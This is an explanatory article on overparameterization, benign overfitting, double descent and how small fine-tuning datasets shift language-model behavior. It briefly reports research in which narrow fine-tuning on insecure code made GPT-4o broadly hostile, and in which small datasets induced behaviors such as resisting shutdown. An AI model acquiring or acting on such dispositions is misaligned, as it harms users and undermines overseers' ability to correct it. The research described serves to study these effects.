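# Overparameterization, benign overfitting and how small amounts of data change a model's behavior

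## Fitting, generalizing and the stages of training a language model

A machine-learning model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit all its training examples exactly. Many neural networks are overparameterized, and two research findings about them seem hard to reconcile.

Models that fit their training data perfectly, including wrong labels, can still predict well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that standard image-recognition networks could fit even completely random labels. When trained on the true labels, the best of these networks classified most new images correctly.

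A small set of examples can change a language model's behavior a great deal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Much smaller sets can have similar effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 training sets of about 150 prompt-and-answer pairs, each of which made a model more likely to show some unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown.

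These findings concern different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. The word "sensitivity" can refer to either quantity, or to a third. Distinguishing the three requires some basic vocabulary.

### Parameters, errors and noise

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that it multiplies and adds by. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A loss function scores how far the network's output lies from the correct answer on each training example, and the training algorithm looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

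L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the loss. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts all of them slightly, and repeats.

Training error is the share of training examples that the trained model gets wrong. Test error is the chance that it gets a new example wrong, which developers estimate on examples they kept out of training. The standard theory assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The assumption fits poorly when someone fine-tunes a language model on code and then asks it about medicine.

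Real labels contain noise because annotators make mistakes, some photographs are too blurred to read, and some outcomes depend partly on chance. If a fraction q of labels is noise, even the best possible rule has a test error of q.

Statisticians long taught that fitting the noise is a mistake, and they had a good argument. Suppose one could train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size. At any given input, the expected squared error then splits into three parts:

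expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average prediction of all those models is from the truth. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around their average. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship underfits, because its bias stays high however much data it is given. A wiggly curve that passes through every point has little bias, but it overfits, because its shape changes with each new training set and its variance is therefore high. As models become more flexible, bias falls and variance rises. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and the modeler tries to choose the level of flexibility where it is lowest.

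Interpolation means fitting the training data with zero error, including any wrong labels. In the classical picture, interpolating models are at the far right of the U-shaped test error curve, where predictions should be bad. Their training error is also no longer a useful guide to test error. If labels are wrong at random with probability q, every classifier has a test error of at least q, so the gap between test error and an interpolating classifier's zero training error is also at least q. With 10% noise, the gap is at least ten percentage points, and collecting more data does not shrink it below that.

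Neural networks interpolate easily. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. It classified every training picture correctly and 89.05% of the test pictures. When they replaced the true labels with random ones, the network still reached 100% on the training pictures but only 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. They also constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, that is roughly 100,000 parameters, so Inception had about sixteen times as many as the construction requires. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to flexibility, though. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but can match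 any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points.

Noise in the training data can still hurt predictions. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks fit the whole training set and still captured the pattern in the remaining true labels, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and predicts almost as well as the best possible rule, requires favorable conditions. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) describe the fitted model in such cases as the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" part that fits the noise and has little effect on other predictions. The U-shaped curve is also incomplete. As a model grows, test error sometimes peaks at the size where an exact fit first becomes possible and then falls again, a pattern known as double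 descent. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) caution that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and the evidence about small datasets mostly concerns the later ones.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing the sum, over every position t in the text, of log P(token t | all earlier tokens). The text usually contains far more tokens than the model has parameters, so the model does not fit it exactly. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably follow instructions. Many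 developers then add a stage called mid-training, which typically uses another 100 to 500 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, science and code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with the answers the developer wants. The task is still to predict the next token, but developers commonly compute the loss only on the answers, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Supervised fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant, and companies often fine-tune the assistant again for a special purpose. People ordinarily expect training on a narrow task to change how the model performs that task "and little else", as Domingues and colleagues put it.

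Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grades come from people or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers used only such checks, so they avoided the errors of a separate grading model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes, so it cannot reinforce one the model never makes.

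Fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, but LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small change to add to them. The weights of one layer form a table of numbers, or matrix, W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, up to a fixed scaling factor, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32, the setting Domingues and colleagues used, adjusts 262,144, or about 1.6% as many.

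That is still a large number compared with a small dataset. A language model contains many such matrices, so a LoRA run can have tens of millions of adjustable numbers for a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Each example contains many tokens, but the adjustable numbers usually still far outnumber the tokens. By this count, a model that was not overparameterized during pretraining becomes overparameterized during fine-tuning.

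### Three kinds of sensitivity

When a developer changes a few training examples and trains again, the size of the change in the model depends on what the developer measures.

*Average sensitivity* is the change in test error, the average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. *Pointwise sensitivity* is the change in the model's answer to a single input. *Dispositional sensitivity* is the change in a disposition, measured on prompts unlike the training data. A disposition is a tendency that appears across many kinds of prompt, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering the user.

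Learning theory has a worst-case version of pointwise sensitivity, called uniform stability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a training algorithm as uniformly stable with constant γ if replacing any one training example changes the loss at any input by at most γ. A small γ guarantees low average sensitivity, because an average cannot exceed its largest term, but average sensitivity can be tiny even when pointwise sensitivity is as large as possible.

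A model can fit a wrong label exactly with little effect on its accuracy on new inputs. For example, a nearest-neighbor rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The rule interpolates, since the closest example to a training input is that input itself. Suppose it has 1,000 training examples, each with the correct one of two labels, and one label is then flipped. The rule is now wrong at that example, and its other answers change only for inputs closer to that example than to any other. If the examples are random draws, this region holds on average a thousandth of new inputs. Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2015) proved in *On the measure of Voronoi cells* that for large samples this average holds for almost any location of the example, and that in high dimensions nearly all regions come close to it. If the rule erred on 5% of new inputs before the flip, it should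 therefore err on about 5.1% afterward at worst.

The effect of a bad data point depends on how locally the model fits its data. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) contrast two ways of fitting points that all lie on a straight line except one. An ordinary regression line tilts toward the bad point, which makes it slightly wrong nearly everywhere, while a curve that bends only near the bad point is wrong only there.

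A method can have low average sensitivity to one bad label and still be harmed by many. In one simulation, Wyner and colleagues gave 80 of 400 examples the less likely label, and the nearest-neighbor rule then predicted the more likely label for only 79% of inputs. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and also fits the training data exactly, did so for 94%.

When labels are noisy, interpolation forces a model to be sensitive at its training inputs. Zhao shows that the expected gap between test error and training error equals the average change in loss on an example when that example replaces another in the training set. For an interpolating classifier, this gap is at least the noise rate q. With 20% noise, putting an example into the training set must therefore lower the chance of error on that example by at least 20 percentage points on average, even if it barely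 changes predictions elsewhere.

Dispositions need a separate measurement because test error covers only inputs from the training source. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) distinguish in-domain prompts, which are of a kind found in the fine-tuning data, from out-of-domain prompts, which are not. They measure a disposition as the share of sampled answers that show it, with another language model as the judge. Dispositional sensitivity is the out-of-domain share after fine-tuning minus the out-of-domain share before. It was 20 percentage points for the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, measured on their selected questions.

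Under the nearest-neighbor rule, a flipped label has no effect on distant inputs, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on code can alter its answers about cooking. For the model's disposition to change greatly, many answers have to change in the same direction. If fine-tuning changed a thousand answers at random, no particular tendency would emerge.

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can lead to broadly harmful behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. But fine-tuning can also increase bad answers simply by damaging the model. Domingues and colleagues therefore count a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the fine-tuning domain and does not come from a loss of ability. For most of their datasets, they also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers and check whether it changes too.

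## Why test error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

In linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the input values, we can calculate exactly how much changes in the training data affect test error on average. In this calculation, noisy labels increase test error most at the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size that can fit the training data exactly. Adding parameters beyond the threshold reduces this effect.

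Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points on a sine curve. A straight line missed the oscillation, and a polynomial of degree 5 followed it well. Near degree 20, the polynomial had just enough coefficients to pass through every point, and it swung wildly between them. At degree 50, it had more coefficients than points, and its test error was lower than at degree 20, which is the second fall in error that gives double descent its name.

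### The calculation for linear regression

Suppose each input x is a list of p numbers, and its label is y = x·β + noise, where β is a list of p true weights. The data are isotropic, meaning the p input values are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. A modeler has n examples and chooses the p weights that minimize the squared error on them. The test error depends on the ratio g = p/n, the noise variance σ², and the signal strength r², the sum of the squared true weights.

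When g is below 1, there are more equations than unknowns and a single best answer. When g is above 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero then converges to the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose weights have the smallest total squared size. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error of this method, meaning the expected squared distance between its prediction and the noise-free answer at a new input. As n and p grow together with g held fixed, the excess error approaches:

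σ² × g/(1 − g), for g below 1

r² × (1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1), for g above 1

The table gives the noise term at five values of g, and the total when the signal is five times as strong as the noise.

| g = p/n | Noise term, in units of σ² | Total excess error if r² = 5σ², in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The noise term grows without limit as g approaches 1 from either side. For this reason, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) likens the threshold to a phase transition. A model with ten times as many parameters as examples fits every noisy label exactly, but the noise adds only 0.11σ² to its error.

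The other term, r² × (1 − 1/g), is bias. With n examples in p dimensions, the training inputs cover n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution has zero weight in the others. On average, those n directions contain a fraction n/p of the signal, so the model misses the remaining 1 − n/p, which equals 1 − 1/g.

### Why near-singular equations magnify noise

Fitting the data exactly means solving n equations for p unknown weights. The equations are near-singular when some are almost linear combinations of the others, and small errors in the labels then cause large errors in the weights.

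A linear model with two weights can only just fit two examples. If their inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), fitting the first requires w₁ = y₁. Fitting the second then requires w₂ = 10 × (y₂ − y₁), because the inputs differ by only 0.1. If noise raises y₂ by 0.1, w₂ rises by 1, and the prediction at a new input (0, 1) is off by 1, ten times the noise.

A third weight removes the problem if it multiplies a feature on which the examples clearly differ. If the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1), the minimum-norm solution can fit the same error of 0.1 exactly by raising w₂ by only about 0.01 and w₃ by about 0.1.

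The same thing happens with random data in many dimensions. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, calculates the effect of adding one example. With 1,000 weights and 999 examples, a new input has a squared length of about 1,000, but only about 1 of that lies outside the directions that the earlier inputs cover. To fit the new label without disturbing the old fits, the solution can change only along the one remaining direction. The new input is very short in that direction, so the weights must change a lot. With 500 examples, about 500 of the squared length lies in new directions, and correcting an error of the same size takes a change about 22 times smaller.

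Well below the threshold, several examples help determine each weight, so their noise partly averages out. At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, so an exact fit requires those weights, however large they are.

### When the second descent goes lower than the first

In the isotropic model, the second descent still leaves a large error. With r² = 5σ², the lowest excess error among exact fits is 3.5σ², at g of about 1.8. Always predicting zero gives 5σ², while a regression with ten examples per parameter gives 0.11σ². Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error in this model always lies below the threshold.

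They also analyze two more realistic cases. In one, the regression uses only some of the features that affect the label, so adding features brings in missing signal and also spreads out the noise, and the lowest error can lie above the threshold. In the other, the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. Each new feature gives more information about the same factors, and for natural settings of the model the error keeps falling as g increases, which resembles the behavior of neural networks. Whether a large model benefits from its size thus depends on how the variation in the data is spread across directions, which effective rank measures.

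### Peaks by model size and training time

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the term "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), but the observation is older. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989.

Belkin and colleagues trained a network with a fixed, random first layer on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Only the output weights were trained, so this was linear regression on N random features. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value any smaller model had reached. The total size of the weights also peaked at N = 10,000 and then shrank, as the linear theory predicts.

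Belkin and colleagues then trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Since the network had ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, it had to fit 40,000 numbers, and the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. They suggest that researchers had overlooked the peak because classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, the peak occupies a narrow range of model sizes, and developers commonly stop training when test error no longer improves.

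In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the experiments to modern networks. They trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, at many widths for up to 4,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 image dataset. With 15% of the training labels wrong, test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training set. With no added label errors, test error plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Anything that made the training set harder to fit, such as more wrong labels, more examples, or randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures, moved the peak toward larger networks.

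The threshold therefore depends on more than the model's size. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They conjecture that greater complexity lowers test error when this number is well below or well above n, the number of training examples, but that test error behaves unusually when it is close to n. The conjecture is informal because they chose the cutoff for "nearly zero" by hand and could not predict how wide the range of unusual behavior would be.

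Longer training also raises effective complexity, so a single network can cross the threshold as it trains. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose and fell again during training. Medium-sized networks could barely fit the data by the end, and their test error followed the usual U-shaped curve, so stopping early gave the lowest error. The smallest networks never reached the threshold, and their test error kept falling.

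*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) separates test error into bias and variance. As networks grew, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Usually bias fell enough to outweigh the rise in variance, so test error fell throughout. Wrong labels made variance rise more, enough to produce a peak in test error.

### When more examples make a fixed model worse

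Adding examples to a model of fixed size lowers g. If the model starts above the threshold, the new data move it toward the peak, and its predictions can get worse even though every new example is as good as the old ones.

Nakkiran works this out for isotropic regression with 1,000 weights, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. His formula gives these excess errors:

| Examples | Bias and other signal error | Error from noise | Total excess error |
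|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error about five times as large, and the model then does no better than one that always predicts zero. The added examples give the model more information about the signal, but they also use up the spare directions that let it fit noise without large weights. With another 110 examples, the model is past the peak, and the error falls to about half of what it was at 900.

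Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to translate German into English. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000, although the larger set helped most sizes. The effect was milder in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, where four times as many examples brought no improvement for a range of model sizes.

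These results depend on training to completion. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data make a model worse when they stopped training at the best moment, though they knew of no reason it couldn't happen.

Average sensitivity therefore depends less on the number of examples than on how close the model is to the threshold. Near the threshold, a 10% change in the amount of ordinary data can change test error severalfold. But with 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples, adding 10% more data only lowers g from 10 to about 9, and the noise term barely changes.

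### Whether parameter count is the right measure

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that some double descent curves come from what the experimenter puts on the horizontal axis. Belkin and colleagues had also reported a peak for decision trees. They enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further and then added more trees, counting both changes as more parameters. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. Enlarging the trees gave an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. The peak appeared at the switch from enlarging the tree to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

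Linear regression has a similar but less visible switch. Once p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution is mathematically identical to an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features. Adding features improves those combinations, but the regression still fits only n quantities. Curth and colleagues controlled the number of combinations and the number of extra features separately, and produced curves with several peaks, some of them away from p = n.

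Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters instead. In all these methods, a prediction at input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s₁(x) to sₙ(x). The effective number of parameters is n times the average, over a set of inputs, of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)². For a rule that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbors, it equals n/k. When measured on new inputs, the count stops rising at the switch and then generally falls. When they plotted test error against this count, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

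If each label has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in a prediction has variance σ² times the sum of squares used in this count. For isotropic regression, the effective count is therefore n times the noise term in the first table, so a model with 10n raw parameters has only about 0.11n effective ones. The count explains well why very large models tolerate noise. But because it is a measure of variance, plotting test error against it comes close to plotting error against one of its own components, so a tidy curve is less surprising.

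Curth and colleagues studied only trees, boosting and linear regression, so their results don't show whether the peaks in deep networks disappear in the same way. A developer who chooses a network's width also sets its raw number of parameters, so the measured peaks still apply to that choice.

### How much the peak matters in practice

Good regularization, meaning any method that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, generally removes the peak. Ridge regression, one such method, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the isotropic model, Hastie and colleagues show that ridge regression with the best penalty beats the exact fit at every value of g. The penalty helps most near the threshold, where an exact fit needs very large weights. But in their hidden-factor model, the best penalty shrinks to zero when g is large, so the exact fit does as well as ridge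 regression can.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of their peaks disappeared when they stopped training at the best time, though one remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise.

Jeffares and van der Schaar use such results to explain why double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. Another reason is that models usually stay below the threshold in pretraining, unlike in fine-tuning. Belkin and colleagues had made the same point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes. They noted that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit it exactly, more than many image networks had at the time.

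Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that double descent is a poor target for explanation in its own right. They warn against theories that fit one curiosity and predict nothing else. As a deliberately absurd example, they show that the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters tracks test error in both double descent and grokking, where a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that double descent is neither new nor unique to deep learning, and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet.

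The best reply, which Jeffares and van der Schaar partly give themselves, is that research on double descent led people to reconsider the bias-variance trade-off, the role of memorization, and the belief that a model which fits noise must predict badly. Those corrections hold even if no developer encounters the peak. The linear formula also meets their standard for usefulness, since it predicts where noise will do harm, how regularization will help, and when more data will hurt.

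### A second descent that stays high

Test error can fall after the threshold and still be high. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) reports this in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing random noise. During training, the model learns to predict the noise added to each of n images, with m different noise samples per image, so it has nm examples to fit.

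Urfin and colleagues solved a simplified version of the problem exactly, using a network with a fixed, random first layer. Test loss peaked when model size was proportional to nm, but it began to rise much earlier, at a size proportional to n. Past the peak, it fell again but leveled off above its earlier minimum. In practice m is often in the thousands, so real diffusion models usually lie on the rising part of the curve, well short of the peak.

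The cause is bias, which kept growing as variance fell. Many noisy copies of each training image cluster around it, and a large enough model learns the best way to restore the n originals. If it learns this perfectly, it only reproduces those images. As in ordinary regression, training still favors a well-behaved solution among the exact fits, but here that solution memorizes the training images.

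Networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters showed the same pattern in experiments on small grayscale photographs of faces. Early stopping removed both the peak and the high plateau in these networks, and a ridge penalty did the same in the solvable model. With the best amount of regularization, large models did better than unregularized models of any size.

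## When fitting noise does no harm

A linear model can fit noisy labels exactly with almost no increase in test error when its inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. It captures the signal through the strong directions and fits the noise mostly through the weak ones. Isotropic data vary equally in all directions, so the second descent in the isotropic model ended well above the best possible error.

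### Why gradient descent finds the smallest exact fit

Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution because each step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the weights. With squared error, the gradient from example i is proportional to the error on that example times its input xᵢ, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the training inputs.

If no training input is a combination of the others, only one such sum fits all n labels. Any other exact fit equals this sum plus a vector v that leaves every training prediction unchanged. That makes v perpendicular to every training input, and so to the sum itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, the other fit's squared size is that of the sum plus that of v, so it is larger. If the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels, the solution is

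θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

If gradient descent starts from nonzero weights, their component perpendicular to all the training inputs never changes. Gradient descent then converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point, so the change in the weights has minimum norm.

### The benign overfitting theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this solution predicts well despite the noise. Their answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread. One can always rotate the axes so that the input values are uncorrelated. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the rotated axes, and set aside the k largest. Two effective ranks then count how many directions of comparable variance remain:

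rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the m remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If one of them has far more variance than the others combined, both ranks are close to 1.

The theorem divides the directions at k*, the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn. Here b is a constant above 1 that depends on the distribution of the inputs. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds this much to the expected error:

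σ² × (k*/n + n/R)

where σ² is the noise variance and R is the value of Rₖ at k = k*. If k* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the noise costs at least a constant fraction of σ².

Both terms have counterparts in the isotropic formulas. In the k* strong directions, the fit behaves like an ordinary regression with k* weights, where noise adds about σ²k*/n to the error when k* is much smaller than n. In the weak directions, the fit behaves like an isotropic model with R weights, where noise adds about σ²n/R when R is much larger than n.

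Suppose there are 100 examples and five directions of variance 1. The table compares two sets of weak directions with the same total variance.

| | 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 | 200 weak directions of variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weak variance | 10 | 10 |
| r₅ and R₅ | 10,000 | 200 |
| k*/n | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| n/R | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Noise cost, up to constants | 0.06σ² | 0.55σ² |

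Even a modeler who knew the five strong directions and ignored the rest would have an excess error of about 0.05σ². With 10,000 weak directions, fitting the noise exactly adds only about 0.01σ² to that.

The constants matter more in the second case. With 200 weak directions, r₅ is only 2n, so the division falls at k* = 5 only if b is at most 2. If b is larger, no division qualifies, and the theorem implies only that the noise adds at least a constant fraction of σ² to the test error. The exact isotropic formula gives about σ² for 200 directions and 100 examples, so the true increase is probably nearer σ² than 0.5σ².

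The weak directions absorb noise because the weak parts of different inputs barely overlap, so the solution can correct the error on one training example with little effect on other predictions. In the first dataset, the weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, while the weak parts of two different inputs have a dot product of about 0.1. To correct an error of 1 on one example, the solution adds a tenth of that example's weak part to the weights, which changes the prediction at a new input by about 0.01. A hundred such corrections with random signs produce a variance of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, which is the n/R term. With 200 weak directions, the dot products are about 0.7, and the same calculation gives a variance of 0.5.

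The weak directions also distort the signal slightly. Because every tag has a squared length of about 10 and the tags barely overlap, the exact fit has the same effect on the strong directions as ridge regression with a penalty of 10. It shrinks their weights to about 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of their true values. Overfitting is therefore benign only if the total weak variance is small compared with n.

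### How fast the variance may decay

Overfitting becomes benign in the limit if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero as n grows. The variances must therefore decay fast enough for their sum to stay small, but slowly enough for the noise to spread across many directions of similar variance.

If the input distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions, almost no rate of decay in the variances meets both conditions. For variances of the form k^(−α) × ln(k+1)^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1, which makes the sum of the variances barely finite.

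Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the number of directions p is finite and grows with n. The main variances can even decay exponentially, provided every direction also has a small extra variance ε. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n, and the total extra variance εp grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case.

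The proof assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent, thin-tailed components. Very wide neural networks can behave almost linearly in their parameters, but their features break the independence assumption, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as the amount of data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if test error approaches the lowest possible value and tempered if it settles above that. It is catastrophic if squared error grows without limit or a classifier ends up no better than guessing.

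They calculated which type occurs in kernel regression, which bases its predictions on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel. This is equivalent to linear regression on a list of features that may be infinite, so a kernel also has a sequence of variances λᵢ. Without a ridge penalty, the results are:

| Decay of λᵢ | Limit of squared test error | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i × (log i)^α), with α > 1 | σ² | Benign |
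| i^(−α), with α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i) or faster | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with the value ασ².

The benign overfitting theorem helps explain the middle row. When λᵢ = i^(−α), rₖ is about k/(α − 1), so k* is about b(α − 1)n, a fixed fraction of n. As the dataset grows, the regression begins to fit the signal in directions that used to absorb noise, and the effective number of weak directions grows no faster than n.

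The variances of several common kernels decay as a power law. For the Laplace kernel, and for the kernel that describes infinitely wide networks of a standard type, the exponent α is 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional data. The noise then adds σ²/d to the lowest possible error, which is a tenth of the noise variance when d is 10. The variances of the smoother Gaussian kernel decay faster than any power law, so fitting the data exactly with it is catastrophic.

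Many real cases are tempered because the dimension of a real task stays fixed as one collects more examples, but much of the theory of benign overfitting lets the dimension grow with the data.

Neural networks showed the same pattern in experiments. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some training labels flipped. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not remove the effect. In their classification experiments with large training sets, each additional percentage point of flipped labels added about one percentage point of test error, the same rate as the nearest-neighbor rule.

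Networks trained to distinguish two kinds of digit approached zero test error as the data grew, despite the flipped labels, when training stopped at the best moment. The harm thus came from fitting the wrong labels later in training. Mallinar and colleagues used moderately sized datasets and leave open whether networks overfit benignly on some other tasks.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places many practical cases between benign and harmful overfitting, but much closer to benign. This is consistent with these results when few labels are wrong. With 1% of labels flipped, a network that fits every label loses about one percentage point of accuracy.

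### Other norms and other kinds of data

The theorem concerns the solution that plain gradient descent finds. Other optimizers can converge to different exact fits. Adam, for example, sometimes converges to the fit whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible (the minimum-ℓ∞-norm solution).

Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that overfitting can be benign for minimum-ℓp-norm solutions with any p above 1, if the input values and the noise are independent and have thin tails. The ℓp norm of a list of weights is the pth root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. The usual minimum-norm solution has p = 2, and earlier results for other values of p mostly required Gaussian inputs. For p = 2, *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) had already given a sufficient condition that allows heavy-tailed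 inputs.

In the simplest version of the new result, a small set of features carries the whole signal, and m other features have the same small variance s². For p = 2, the main conditions are that s²m is much smaller than n and m is much larger than n. The first dataset above meets both, since s²m is 10, n is 100 and m is 10,000. For the ℓ∞ norm, s²m² must be much smaller than n, but in that dataset it is 100,000. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest weight, so a solution can use all 10,000 weak features without increasing its norm, and they can fit part of the signal in place of the features that carry it. Whether a dataset allows benign overfitting can therefore depend on the optimizer.

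The case p = 1 is different. Earlier work found benign overfitting there for Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir show that if each input value is instead plus or minus a fixed number with equal probability, the excess error can grow at least in proportion to σ² log n. More data then makes the exact fit worse, so the earlier results depended on the Gaussian assumption.

### Results on transformers

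Theorems about benign overfitting in transformers cover only highly simplified models. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies one attention layer followed by a linear layer. Each input has two tokens, one with a fixed signal for its class and one with random noise, and a fraction q of the labels is wrong. The outcome depends on N × SNR², where N is the number of examples and SNR is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise. If this product is above some constant, the model learns the signal first, and test error approaches q, the lowest possible value. If the product is too small, the model fits the noise instead, and test loss stays high.

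The proof also requires an enormous number of dimensions. With 100 examples, a target training loss of 0.1, and signal and noise of equal length, it requires about 100⁴/0.1⁴, or 10¹².

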